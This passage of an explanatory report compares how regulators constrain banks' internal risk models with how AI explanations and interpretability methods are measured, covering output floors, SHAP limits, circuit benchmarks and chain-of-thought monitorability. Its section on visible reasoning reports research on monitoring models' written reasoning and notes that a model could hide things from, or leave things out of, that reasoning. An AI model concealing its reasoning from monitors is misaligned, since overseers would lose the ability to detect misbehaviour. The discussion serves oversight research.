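*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations for large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected number, but the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 in 2007–2009. A bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter.

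A bank that understated its VaR reduced its capital requirement immediately and faced a penalty later, if at all. Under the Basel rules of the time, supervisors multiplied VaR by three to set the capital requirement, and raised the multiplier, up to a maximum of four, if a bank's losses exceeded its VaR on more than four days in a year. A bank short of capital might accept that trade-off, hoping to raise money more cheaply by the time the penalty arrived.

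The crisis could also have reduced a bank's capital and made its risk model less accurate at the same time. Begley and colleagues controlled for shocks that affected every bank in a quarter, but not for shocks that hit one bank's positions especially hard, so they also compared banks just above and just below the five-exception threshold. A bank that has just crossed the threshold already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so another exception has smaller consequences. These banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below the threshold.

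The comparison assumes that models don't suddenly get worse at the threshold. A bank with five exceptions may well have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, but probably not one that is five times worse. The researchers also found that reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility when a bank had less equity. One possible explanation is that these banks chose volatility settings that kept the estimate low.

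*A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* presents evidence that banks report lower risk weights for their loans when their trading is riskier, especially if they have little capital to spare. A supervisor who reviewed only the loan model could easily miss the reason for the lower weights.

### Risk weights after approval

The broadest study, and the hardest to interpret, is Mariathasan and Merrouche's *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2013), which covers 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's use of the IRB approach, its risk-weighted assets (RWA) fell by an average of 2.9% of total assets. That was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

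Such a fall may have occurred because the bank moved into safer loans, measured risk more accurately, made honest modelling mistakes or manipulated its estimates. Mariathasan and Merrouche favour manipulation as at least part of the explanation, because the fall was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was also smaller in countries with stricter external audits and larger where a supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand only at those that had not yet adopted the IRB approach.

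They also found that bad loans didn't increase at weakly capitalised banks after approval. This counts against honest mistakes as the explanation, since a bank that misjudges borrowers should have more bad loans. But a weak bank may be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad.

The study can't rule out that the average bank moved into safer loans. Few banks published enough detail about their lending, so controlling for loan type left only 148 observations, and the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect at weakly capitalised banks remained significant. Regulators had also intended the IRB approach to lower capital requirements slightly, so some of the fall was expected.

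The German study is the most convincing of the four, because it compares risk estimates for the same company under different incentives and also checks them against defaults. The others have weaker designs, but they found the same link between low capital and low risk estimates in different countries and kinds of business. None of the four proves that banks underestimated risks deliberately, but regulators didn't need such proof to act, because a bank that does so by accident is just as short of capital.

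### Common definitions

The EU's first response was to keep the models but give banks fewer choices. In 2016 the EBA published a roadmap for repairing IRB models, which led to a common definition of default and detailed rules for estimating PD and loss given default (LGD). The ECB gives some hypothetical examples of how much these choices can matter:

| Choice | More cautious method | Less cautious method |
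|---|---|---|
| Averaging seven years of default rates | Average the yearly rates: 3.1% | Divide all defaults by all borrowers: 2.7% |
| Choosing the years | 2005–2017: 1.6% | 2013–2017: 0.8% |
| Discounting money recovered after a default | At 5.5% a year: LGD of 69.5% | At 2% a year: LGD of 66.7% |

In the first example, the bank had grown while defaults were becoming rarer, so dividing all defaults by all borrowers gave the good years more weight. EU law requires the average of the yearly rates, but inspectors found several banks dividing the totals instead. In the second, the shorter period leaves out the financial crisis and halves the default rate. A bank could have defended this choice because the law requires at least five years of data. Under the EBA's guidelines, the data must now also reflect bad years. An honest analyst could have made any of these choices, so common definitions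 help even if nobody is gaming the rules.

The guidelines on PD and LGD became binding only in January 2022, almost six years after the roadmap, and banks had to rebuild many of their models to comply. Banks still have to judge which years are representative.

The final Basel III reforms took a similar step for banks without internal models. According to Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III*, the reforms aligned the standardised definition of default with the IRB definition, so it covers signs of trouble such as write-offs as well as payments 90 days late.

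### Inspecting the models

Common definitions help only if banks follow them. Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB checked whether they did through its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigators recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, about 30% of them serious. They found at least one serious problem with the LGD estimates in 95% of the investigations that covered LGD models for consumer and small-business loans. For PD, the figure was 67%.

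The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, 74% of which restricted how a bank could use a model or made the bank adjust the model's results. Together with model changes the ECB approved during the review, these measures raised the RWA covered by the models by about 12%, or €275 billion. The banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points. The ECB (2021) described this as a discovery that banks held more risk than they had estimated.

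The €275 billion doesn't measure how much banks had manipulated their models, because some of the shortcomings arose from unclear rules or from national supervisors interpreting the same rules differently, and others were technical errors or missing documents. The review did make some estimates more alike, and the ECB calculated that differences in LGD for large companies and financial institutions fell considerably. This was partly automatic, because when inspectors didn't trust a bank's LGD model, the ECB often required the bank to use at least the standard regulatory value, and differences disappear between banks that use the same value.

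For trading models, the ECB also used its inspectors' judgements to set each bank's VaR multiplier, based on how many problems remained and how serious they were. On average, it added 0.63 to the legal minimum of three. About half of the banks received a higher multiplier than before, while the others' multipliers fell or stayed the same. Using one scale made the penalties easier to compare, even though the underlying problems were quite different.

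Researchers disagree about how effective better supervision can be. Mariathasan and Merrouche found less evidence of manipulation where scrutiny was stronger, and later suggested that regulators might calculate the models' inputs themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would work, because banks would adapt to the regulator's model too. They also note that German supervisors examined models one by one and couldn't see the interest rates on individual loans, so they lacked some of the evidence that later exposed the bias.

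More detailed rules can also fail to improve banks' risk estimates. Sizova found that after a US reform meant to capture trading risks more fully, banks reported lower risk and understated it more often. Scrutiny probably helps, but banks still have an incentive to report low estimates, even with inspections and more detailed rules.

### Minimum inputs and banned models

The final Basel III reforms also limit how far a low estimate can reduce required capital. One method is an input floor, a minimum value for a number the bank enters into the capital formula. Under the Basel Framework, the lowest PD a bank can use for a company is now 0.05%, up from 0.03%. The lowest LGD for an unsecured loan to a company is 25%, where the bank can still estimate LGD itself.

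Under the LGD floor, a bank that estimated LGD at 19% would have to use 25%, which would raise its capital requirement for the loan by almost a third. The PD floor is much weaker. The average reported PD for the safest quarter of the German loans was already just above it, so the floor would have done little to correct the worst underestimation that Behn and colleagues found.

The reforms also stop banks from using their own models to set capital for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, and for changes in the value of derivatives when the other party becomes less creditworthy. For loans to large companies and financial institutions, banks can still estimate PD but must use a standard LGD. The ECB found that some banks had too little representative data to estimate LGD properly for these borrowers, so replacing banks' estimates with a standard value loses less information here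 than it would in consumer lending.

However, banning one estimate may lead banks to adjust another further. Behn and colleagues compared German banks that estimated only PD with banks that also estimated LGD. The banks that estimated both had lower risk weights and higher losses, which supports the ban. But in the last three years of the data, the banks that estimated only PD underestimated it more. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with banks adjusting PD further when it is the only estimate they control.

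### The output floor

The output floor limits how low a bank's total RWA can be, whatever method the bank uses. The bank calculates the total twice, once using its approved models and once using only the standardised rules. It must then use the higher of the modelled figure and 72.5% of the standardised figure.

RWA used = max(modelled RWA, 0.725 × standardised RWA)

A bank with standardised RWA of 100 and modelled RWA of 55 must use the floor of 72.5. Its minimum capital at 8% rises from 4.4 to 5.8. If it had capital of 6, its reported capital ratio would fall from 10.9% to 8.3%.

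| Standardised RWA | Modelled RWA | RWA the bank must use | Minimum capital |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 55 | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 40 | 72.5 | 5.8 |

The bank in the third row would gain nothing by lowering its estimates to the level in the fourth. The bank in the first row could still save 1.4 of capital by reducing its modelled RWA from 90 to 72.5. The floor therefore limits the reward for low estimates but doesn't remove it. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, very low estimates for one portfolio can avoid triggering it if the estimates for another are high.

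Critics object that the floor makes capital less sensitive to risk. Suppose the floor already binds, and a bank can lend 100 to either of two companies that both have a standardised risk weight of 100%. Its model gives the safer company a risk weight of 30% and the riskier one 90%. The loans would require 2.4 and 7.2 of capital without the floor, but each requires 5.8 with it. The riskier company will pay more interest, so the bank has a reason to prefer it.

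This is a serious objection, because regulators introduced internal models largely to solve the same problem. The first Basel rules put loans into a few broad categories, and banks could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in each. Models steered lending towards companies with low PDs. In Germany, banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, with larger increases for companies they rated as safe. But banks also underestimated defaults most for those companies.

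The best-known defence of simple rules is *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane, then an official at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros. They argued that, just as a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics, simple rules can work better than complex ones when the future is uncertain and there are few past crises to learn from. They favoured giving more weight to the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without weighting the assets by risk.

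Some evidence supports this view. In an earlier version of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) compared how well the risk-weighted ratio and the leverage ratio predicted bank failures in 2007–2010. Among banks under the newer Basel rules, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failures better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was more reliable when that risk was high. A regulator who cares mostly about crises would therefore have good reason to look at the leverage ratio.

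Simple measures have their own weaknesses. If a bank overvalues its mortgage securities, for example, its leverage ratio will look too strong. A bank that faced only a leverage requirement would also hold the same capital against a government bond as against a loan to a struggling restaurant chain. Mariathasan and Merrouche, in *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, favor using both risk-based and leverage requirements. They cite a theoretical model in which a leverage requirement gives banks less reason to misreport risk. The final Basel III reforms use a complicated combination of internal models, floors and a leverage ratio, which makes sense given the evidence.

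### National rules in 2026

The EU, the UK and the United States helped to agree the 72.5% floor, but none of them had it fully in force in 2026. The EU began to apply most of the reforms in January 2025 and is phasing in the floor, which is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. The UK's rules take effect in January 2027, with a floor of 60% that also rises to 72.5% in 2030. The EU and the UK have both postponed parts of the new rules on market risk.

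Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the United States has instead required its largest banks to meet their capital ratios under both the standardised rules and their own models, so the higher figure for risk-weighted assets generally determines how much capital they need. In 2023, US regulators proposed to stop banks from using their own credit models to calculate capital. Banks fought the proposal, and the regulators never finalised that version.

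In 2026, a bank with standardised RWA of 100 and modelled RWA of 55 would have to use 55 in the EU, because the temporary floor is no higher than its modelled figure. It would also use 55 in the UK, where the floor has not yet started, but 100 in the United States.

Even when the EU and the UK both reach 72.5%, they won't always be taking a percentage of the same number. The main difference concerns companies without a credit rating. The Basel standard generally gives them a risk weight of 100%, but very few European companies have a rating. In the German study, only 0.1% did. Until the end of 2032, the EU lets banks use 65% in the floor calculation if they put an unrated company's PD at 0.5% or less. The UK lets banks choose between 100% for all unrated companies and a split of 65% for those that the bank considers investment grade (relatively safe) and 135% for the rest. For a loan of 100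 to a large company, the floor would be:

| Rule in 2030 | Unrated company with a PD of 0.4%, investment grade | Unrated company with a PD of 2%, not investment grade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basel standard | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| EU | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| UK, single weight | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| UK, split weights | 47.1 | 97.9 |

The EU and the UK have good reasons to distinguish between safe and risky companies, since a single risk weight would penalise safe borrowers for lacking a rating. But a bank in the EU gets the lower weight by using its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default, and the floor was meant to constrain those estimates.

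## What explanation metrics measure and whether scores compare across models

AI explanations have no common unit of measurement. Banks express modelled and standardised risk in the same unit, which allowed regulators to set the output floor at 72.5%. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), by Ramachandram and colleagues at Canada's Vector Institute, most regulatory documents don't specify which explanation metrics to use or how to report the results.

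A regulator that wanted to fill this gap could choose among several metrics from the research literature. Some test whether the inputs named in an explanation affected the output. Others measure how stable or short the explanation is, or whether it helps people predict the model's behavior. All are easy to calculate, but the scores usually depend on the model as well as the quality of the explanation.

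### Removing the important inputs

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered most, the output should change when those inputs disappear. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used this idea to define two metrics for models that classify text. The same metrics can be applied to a loan model's top-ranked inputs:

Comprehensiveness = p(all inputs) − p(all inputs except the top-ranked ones)

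Sufficiency = p(all inputs) − p(top-ranked inputs only)

Here p is the probability that the model gives its original prediction. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80, and the explanation names income and debt. If the probability falls to 0.30 without those two inputs, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If the probability is 0.75 with only those two inputs, sufficiency is 0.05. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a good explanation has high comprehensiveness but, confusingly, low sufficiency.

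Comprehensiveness can be higher for a more confident model because its predicted probability can drop further when inputs are removed. A second model might give "refuse" a probability of 0.55 for this applicant, and 0.40 with all the applicant's information removed. Even an explanation that included every relevant input would then have a comprehensiveness of only 0.15.

Scores also vary between tasks. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), one type of explanation scored 0.13 for comprehensiveness on questions about medical trials and 0.05 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A trick raised the first score to 0.61 without making the model more accurate. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and didn't claim to have found the best metrics.

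### What replaces a removed input

A loan model that expects an income can't run without one, so the analyst has to enter something in its place. Take an invented model that uses only income:

Probability of refusal = 0.90 − 0.01 × income in thousands

An applicant who earns 30,000 has a 0.60 probability of refusal. The explanation "low income" is plainly correct, but its comprehensiveness depends on the replacement:

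| Replacement for the income of 30,000 | New probability of refusal | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Average refused applicant: 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Average applicant: 50,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Income accounts for a fair amount of the difference between this applicant and the average applicant, but almost none of the difference between this applicant and others the bank refused. Because the answer depends on the comparison group, the two groups that US rules accept for refusal letters can also give different answers.

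Requiring every bank to use its average applicant wouldn't solve the problem. The same model and the same applicant would produce a comprehensiveness score of 0.05 at a bank for students, where the average income is 35,000, and 0.50 at a bank for professionals, where it is 80,000.

Replacements can also create applicants who couldn't exist, such as someone with no income who has always paid a large mortgage on time. The model probably wasn't trained on any applicants like this, so its output may be weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

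Some explanation methods calculate attributions by comparing a case with reference data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) explains that SHAP compares the case with the training data, whereas Integrated Gradients, another common method, usually compares it with a single example, such as a black image. A bank could therefore produce an explanation using one comparison and score it using another.

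### Two correct explanations with opposite scores

Even with the same replacement value, two correct explanations can get opposite scores. Suppose x1 is 1 if the bank's own records show a missed payment, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 from a credit bureau. Model A refuses an applicant (output 1) only if x1 is 1. Model B refuses if either x1 or x2 is 1. For an applicant who has missed a payment, with 0 as the replacement value, the results are:

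| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| SHAP attribution to x1 and x2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output without the top-ranked input | 0 | 1 |
| **Comprehensiveness, removing one input** | **1** | **0** |
| Comprehensiveness, removing both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, keeping the top-ranked input | 0 | 0 |

Both attributions are correct. Model A relies entirely on x1, and Model B relies equally on two inputs, either of which is enough on its own. But if a regulator required a comprehensiveness score of at least 0.5 when one input is removed, A would pass and B would fail.

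The two models would also refuse the same people. Their decisions would differ only for an applicant with a missed payment in one record but not the other, and no such applicant exists if x2 is a true copy. The threshold would therefore penalise B for having a spare input, which a bank might want in case one data source is unavailable.

Removing two inputs instead of one would fix this example, but a model with three copies would still score 0. The analyst could instead remove related inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this by proving that ordinary attributions can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, while attributions to groups can. However, real inputs are rarely exact copies. Income and rent may be strongly correlated without measuring the same thing, so two banks could reasonably disagree about whether to group them.

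A regulator could instead compare each explanation with the best one possible for the same model. No single input would score above 0 for Model B, so its explanation would get the top score. But if a model has 50 inputs and the explanation names five, finding the best explanation means checking about 2.1 million combinations for each applicant. Comprehensiveness is much easier to use for choosing between two explanations of one model than for setting a pass mark for every model.

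### Stability and complexity

A supervisor may also want similar applicants to get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this with the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the inputs:

Instability at x = maximum of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ close to x

Here φ is the list of attributions and the vertical bars denote distance. If a small change in income moves an applicant by 0.01 on the bank's scale, and the attribution to income falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the attribution to debt rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.42/0.01, or 42. If the bank rescaled its inputs so that the same change in income counted as 0.1, the ratio would be 4.2.

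Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that popular methods did badly on this test. In one case, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The model's probability for the correct breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the explanations were very different. They also warned that no single value of the metric is ideal, and used it only to compare methods.

Sometimes an explanation should change quickly because the model does. If a bank's model treats incomes above and below 40,000 very differently, a faithful explanation will change near that point. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a limit on the instability of two methods, one of them a version of LIME:

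Maximum instability = steepest slope of the model / (2σ)

σ is the size of the random changes the method makes to the inputs. A model that is twice as steep has a limit twice as high, even with the same method and settings. A bank could lower the limit by increasing σ, but the explanation would then describe a wider range of applicants and less of what happened to this applicant.

A stability threshold could also affect which model a bank chooses. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), models trained to give more stable explanations made less accurate predictions. Stable explanations can also be uninformative. A method that attributed every decision half to income and half to debt would be perfectly stable, whatever the model did.

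Complexity is simpler to measure. One version counts the inputs whose attribution exceeds some minimum t:

Complexity = number of inputs with |φ| > t

This assumes that shorter explanations are easier to understand, which seems reasonable for someone reading a refusal letter but less so for a validator looking for faults. The count also depends on how the bank divides up its data, since an address could be one input or five. The correct explanation names one input for Model A and two for Model B, so B would score worse on this metric too.

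### Testing people instead of models

The most direct test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. One group of people sees only the applicants' details, and another also sees the explanations:

Gain = share of correct predictions with explanations − share without them

How much an explanation can improve someone's predictions depends on the model. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time, so a perfect explanation could add at most 10 percentage points. If the bank refuses half, it could add up to 50 points.

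Bilodeau and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring two success rates separately. Suppose the question is whether a higher income would help an applicant. One rate is how often the user answers correctly when it would help, and the other is how often the user answers correctly when it wouldn't. For someone who ignores the explanation and guesses, the two rates always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other.

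Results also depend on which people judge the explanations. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which laypeople trusted explanations that represented the model accurately, while experts trusted those that matched what they already knew. DeYoung and colleagues similarly distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not the model used the reasons given. For example, a loan officer might accept low income as the reason for a refusal when the model had used the applicant's postcode. A prediction test could expose this mistake, but only if it included applicants with the same income and different postcodes.

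### When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different results for the same decision without either being wrong. For Model B, SHAP attributes half of the refusal to each record of the missed payment. A method that removes one input at a time and measures the change would give both records a score of 0, because the remaining record is always enough to cause the refusal. A supervisor who saw only the second result might conclude that missed payments didn't matter to the model.

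Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME and SHAP on synthetic data with two inputs. Both methods gave stable explanations of a simple linear model, but their explanations of a neural network varied between neighbouring points and often contradicted each other. The example is small, but it suggests that if one bank's explanation methods agree more than another's, this may be because its model is simpler rather than because its explanations are better.

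Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more serious limitation. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. A method is "complete" if the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison group:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average f(comparison group)

It is "linear" if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect.

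These properties sound sensible, but they don't tell an applicant what would happen if something changed. Suppose two models use only income to estimate the probability of approval:

| Income | Model C | Model D |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45,000 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 50,000 (the comparison) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Any complete method must attribute −0.10 to income in both models, since that is the gap between 0.50 and 0.60. But earning another 5,000 would help the applicant under Model C and hurt them under Model D.

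Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, a user who has only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing on such questions. Raising an input with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and an input with an attribution of zero may still be relevant.

This is a worst-case result, because the user has to succeed for every model in the class, including strange ones like Model D. Many lenders would never use a model that penalized a higher income. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to strange models. The problem doesn't arise for linear models. For extremely small changes in an input, simpler methods that measure the model's slope at that point are reliable, but SHAP still isn't.

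Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model many times to find out, as in a counterfactual test. The result of such a test is easier to compare between banks than a SHAP value, provided the banks test the same change and hold the same other inputs fixed.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to use such properties to score explanation methods against the Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each part of the Act, they gave a weight of 1 to properties they judged mandatory, 0.75 to preferable ones and 0.5 to partial requirements. A method's score is the mean of its weighted averages for the groups. They excluded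 methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as those that explain only single decisions when the Act calls for a description of the whole model.

SHAP came first for every provision:

| Part of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanation to the person affected | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |
| Articles 13–14: information for deployers and human oversight | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | Partial dependence plots (0.65) |
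| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical file | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | Partial dependence plots (0.70) |

The second place for Anchors under Article 86 shows how the averaging works. Anchors explains a decision with a short if-then rule. Sovrano and colleagues gave it the lowest possible rating for stability, because its rules can change from one run to the next, although they consider stability mandatory under Article 86. The calculation was:

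- Faithfulness: (4/5 + 3/5) / 2 = 0.70
- Robustness: (1 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 3/5) / 1.5 = 0.33
- Complexity: 5/5 = 1.00
- Overall: (0.70 + 0.33 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.68

In Anchors' overall score, the brevity of its rules made up for their instability. A court might not accept that trade-off if an applicant requested the explanation twice and got two different reasons. The ranking is also fragile. If Anchors had received 4 instead of 5 for brevity, its overall score would have been 0.61 and it would have dropped from second to fifth.

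The ratings are the weakest part of the study. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them, then revised them all using the research literature, but didn't run the methods on any model. The rankings held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't test changes to the ratings. They say that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study, and that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

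SHAP's perfect ratings for including the right inputs and leaving out the wrong ones are also hard to reconcile with the impossibility result. SHAP can divide up a score correctly and still mislead an applicant about what to change, the kind of information the EU's Court of Justice suggested giving in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A rating for SHAP in general also can't show whether a particular bank's explanations are good. Models A and B would get the same legal score because both banks used SHAP, even though one explanation has a comprehensiveness of 1 and the other 0.

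### Benchmarks for circuits in language models

SHAP and LIME work from a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers also search language models for circuits, the internal connections that produce a given behaviour. In the FSI's terms, a circuit is evidence of interpretability, not explainability. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods of finding circuits.

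One of the benchmark's tasks is to complete a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, in which John gives something away and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. To test a circuit, the benchmark keeps it intact and gives every other part of the model the values it would have had for a different sentence. It then measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

Faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with everything replaced) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything replaced)

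Suppose the full model's preference is 4, replacing everything reverses it to −4, and the circuit alone gives 2.4. Faithfulness is then (2.4 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6.4/8, or 0.8. Dividing by the full range removes the advantage that confident models have on comprehensiveness.

Researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two metrics. Both combine results for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The circuit performance ratio measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance measures how far circuits' behavior is from the full model's, and 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 would score well on the performance ratio because it outperforms the model, but it would add 0.5 to the distance.

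The distance for the same method can differ greatly between two models on the same sentence task:

| How the researchers found the circuit | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose connections at random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replaced each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimated the effect of replacement, using values from a different sentence | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimated the effect of replacement, using average values | 0.29 | 0.18 |

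Replacing each connection in turn worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 and poorly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the method is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples. The bottom two rows differ only in the replacement value. Changing that value changed the distance from 0.03 to 0.29 on GPT-2 but had little effect on Qwen-2.5.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, replacing each connection in turn scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random choices. This method had nearly the best result on GPT-2, but it failed to find the known circuit in the small model. Without a known circuit, they say, it is hard to tell the best and worst possible scores for a model. They designed the metrics to compare methods, not individual circuits, so a regulator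 who used them to compare two firms' models would be using them for a different purpose.

Newer methods haven't removed the differences between models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested submitted methods on data the entrants couldn't see. One new method had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5. Another stayed at or below 0.08 for eight combinations of model and task but reached 0.45 on a ninth. The competition included only combinations in which the model got at least 75% of the answers right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind a skill the model lacks. As a result, the sentence task is the only one that covers all four language models.

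The benchmark's other part tests whether a model uses a particular concept. For example, Mueller and colleagues proposed that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. They gave a model 17 + 25 but replaced its supposed "carry" signal with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they had found the right signal, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With one leading method, the best results matched the prediction 65% of the time on Llama-3.1 but only 35% on Gemma-2. The score can't show whether the method missed the signal in Gemma-2 or Gemma-2 adds numbers in some other way.

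These tests also use small models and short answers. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most such methods need access to a model's internal weights, which developers of leading commercial models usually keep private. They argue that the field lacks agreed standards and should judge explanations by the decisions they make possible. A bank could do this by recording whether an explanation led its validators to find and fix a fault, but the number of faults found would also depend on the skill of the validators and the quality of the model.

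### Visible reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation that needs no separate method, and a supervisor can read it without knowing about SHAP. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, argued that people could monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that this opportunity may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the 2025 paper also asked developers to report monitorability, and the EU's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the EU AI Office.

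Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. Suppose one model gets 80% of a set of questions about loan documents right when it writes out its reasoning and 30% when it doesn't. A newer model gets 90% with written reasoning and 85% without. The newer model is more accurate, but it barely needs the text. Like Model B, it can reach the answer through written reasoning or through hidden computation. The text may still be accurate, but the model could leave something out of it without giving a worse answer.

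OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how a model's development affects two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well the model performs without writing out its reasoning. The second is how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, since a model with more control could hide things from a monitor. Models reasoned better without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

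OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but takes them as evidence that models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The blogger draganover (2026) reached a similar conclusion about initial training in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and called on all leading developers to publish the relationship between intelligence and monitorability for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

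The effect of later training is less predictable. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control over the reasoning fell quickly with more training after the initial stage, in two families of models with public weights. The November study found that reinforcement learning could increase this control. Both results may be right for the models and training methods studied, but a supervisor couldn't use either to predict the effect on a different model.

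Developers can also train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its answer. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without that problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

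A monitorability score for one model therefore can't safely be applied to another with different training, even if both started from the same base model. Suppose two banks license the same language model to review loan applications, and the developer publishes the model's score. One bank uses the model as supplied, while the other trains it further on its own decisions. The published score describes only the first bank's model. To compare the two, a supervisor would have to test the version each bank uses, on the same tasks and with the same monitor, and repeat the test whenever either bank retrained its model.

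## Whether independent analysts reach the same explanation

A supervisor who doubts a bank's explanation can ask a second analyst for another. If both analysts are competent and use the same model and software, their explanations should at least be compatible. They can differ in wording and detail, but one shouldn't attribute a behaviour to the model's early layers while the other attributes it to the late ones. A similar exercise for explanations would have many analysts explain the same model, whereas the Basel Committee's common-portfolio exercises had many models assess the same loans.

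Most of the evidence below concerns circuits, because researchers have tested agreement between analysts most thoroughly for them. The figures don't apply to SHAP or LIME.

Independent analysts have failed to reach the same explanation in at least one published case. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research teams published contradictory, peer-reviewed explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third team later found that each explanation was partly correct, but that the two teams' methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

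### How an analyst finds a circuit

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block called an MLP, which processes the information at each word. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, has 156 of these components and 32,491 connections between them. The usual search for the circuit behind a behaviour, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, has six steps:

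1. Choose a sentence that shows the behaviour, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary".
2. Write a corrupted version without the crucial clue. With three different names (Gary, Nora and Naomi), no name appears twice, so nothing indicates who receives the flowers.
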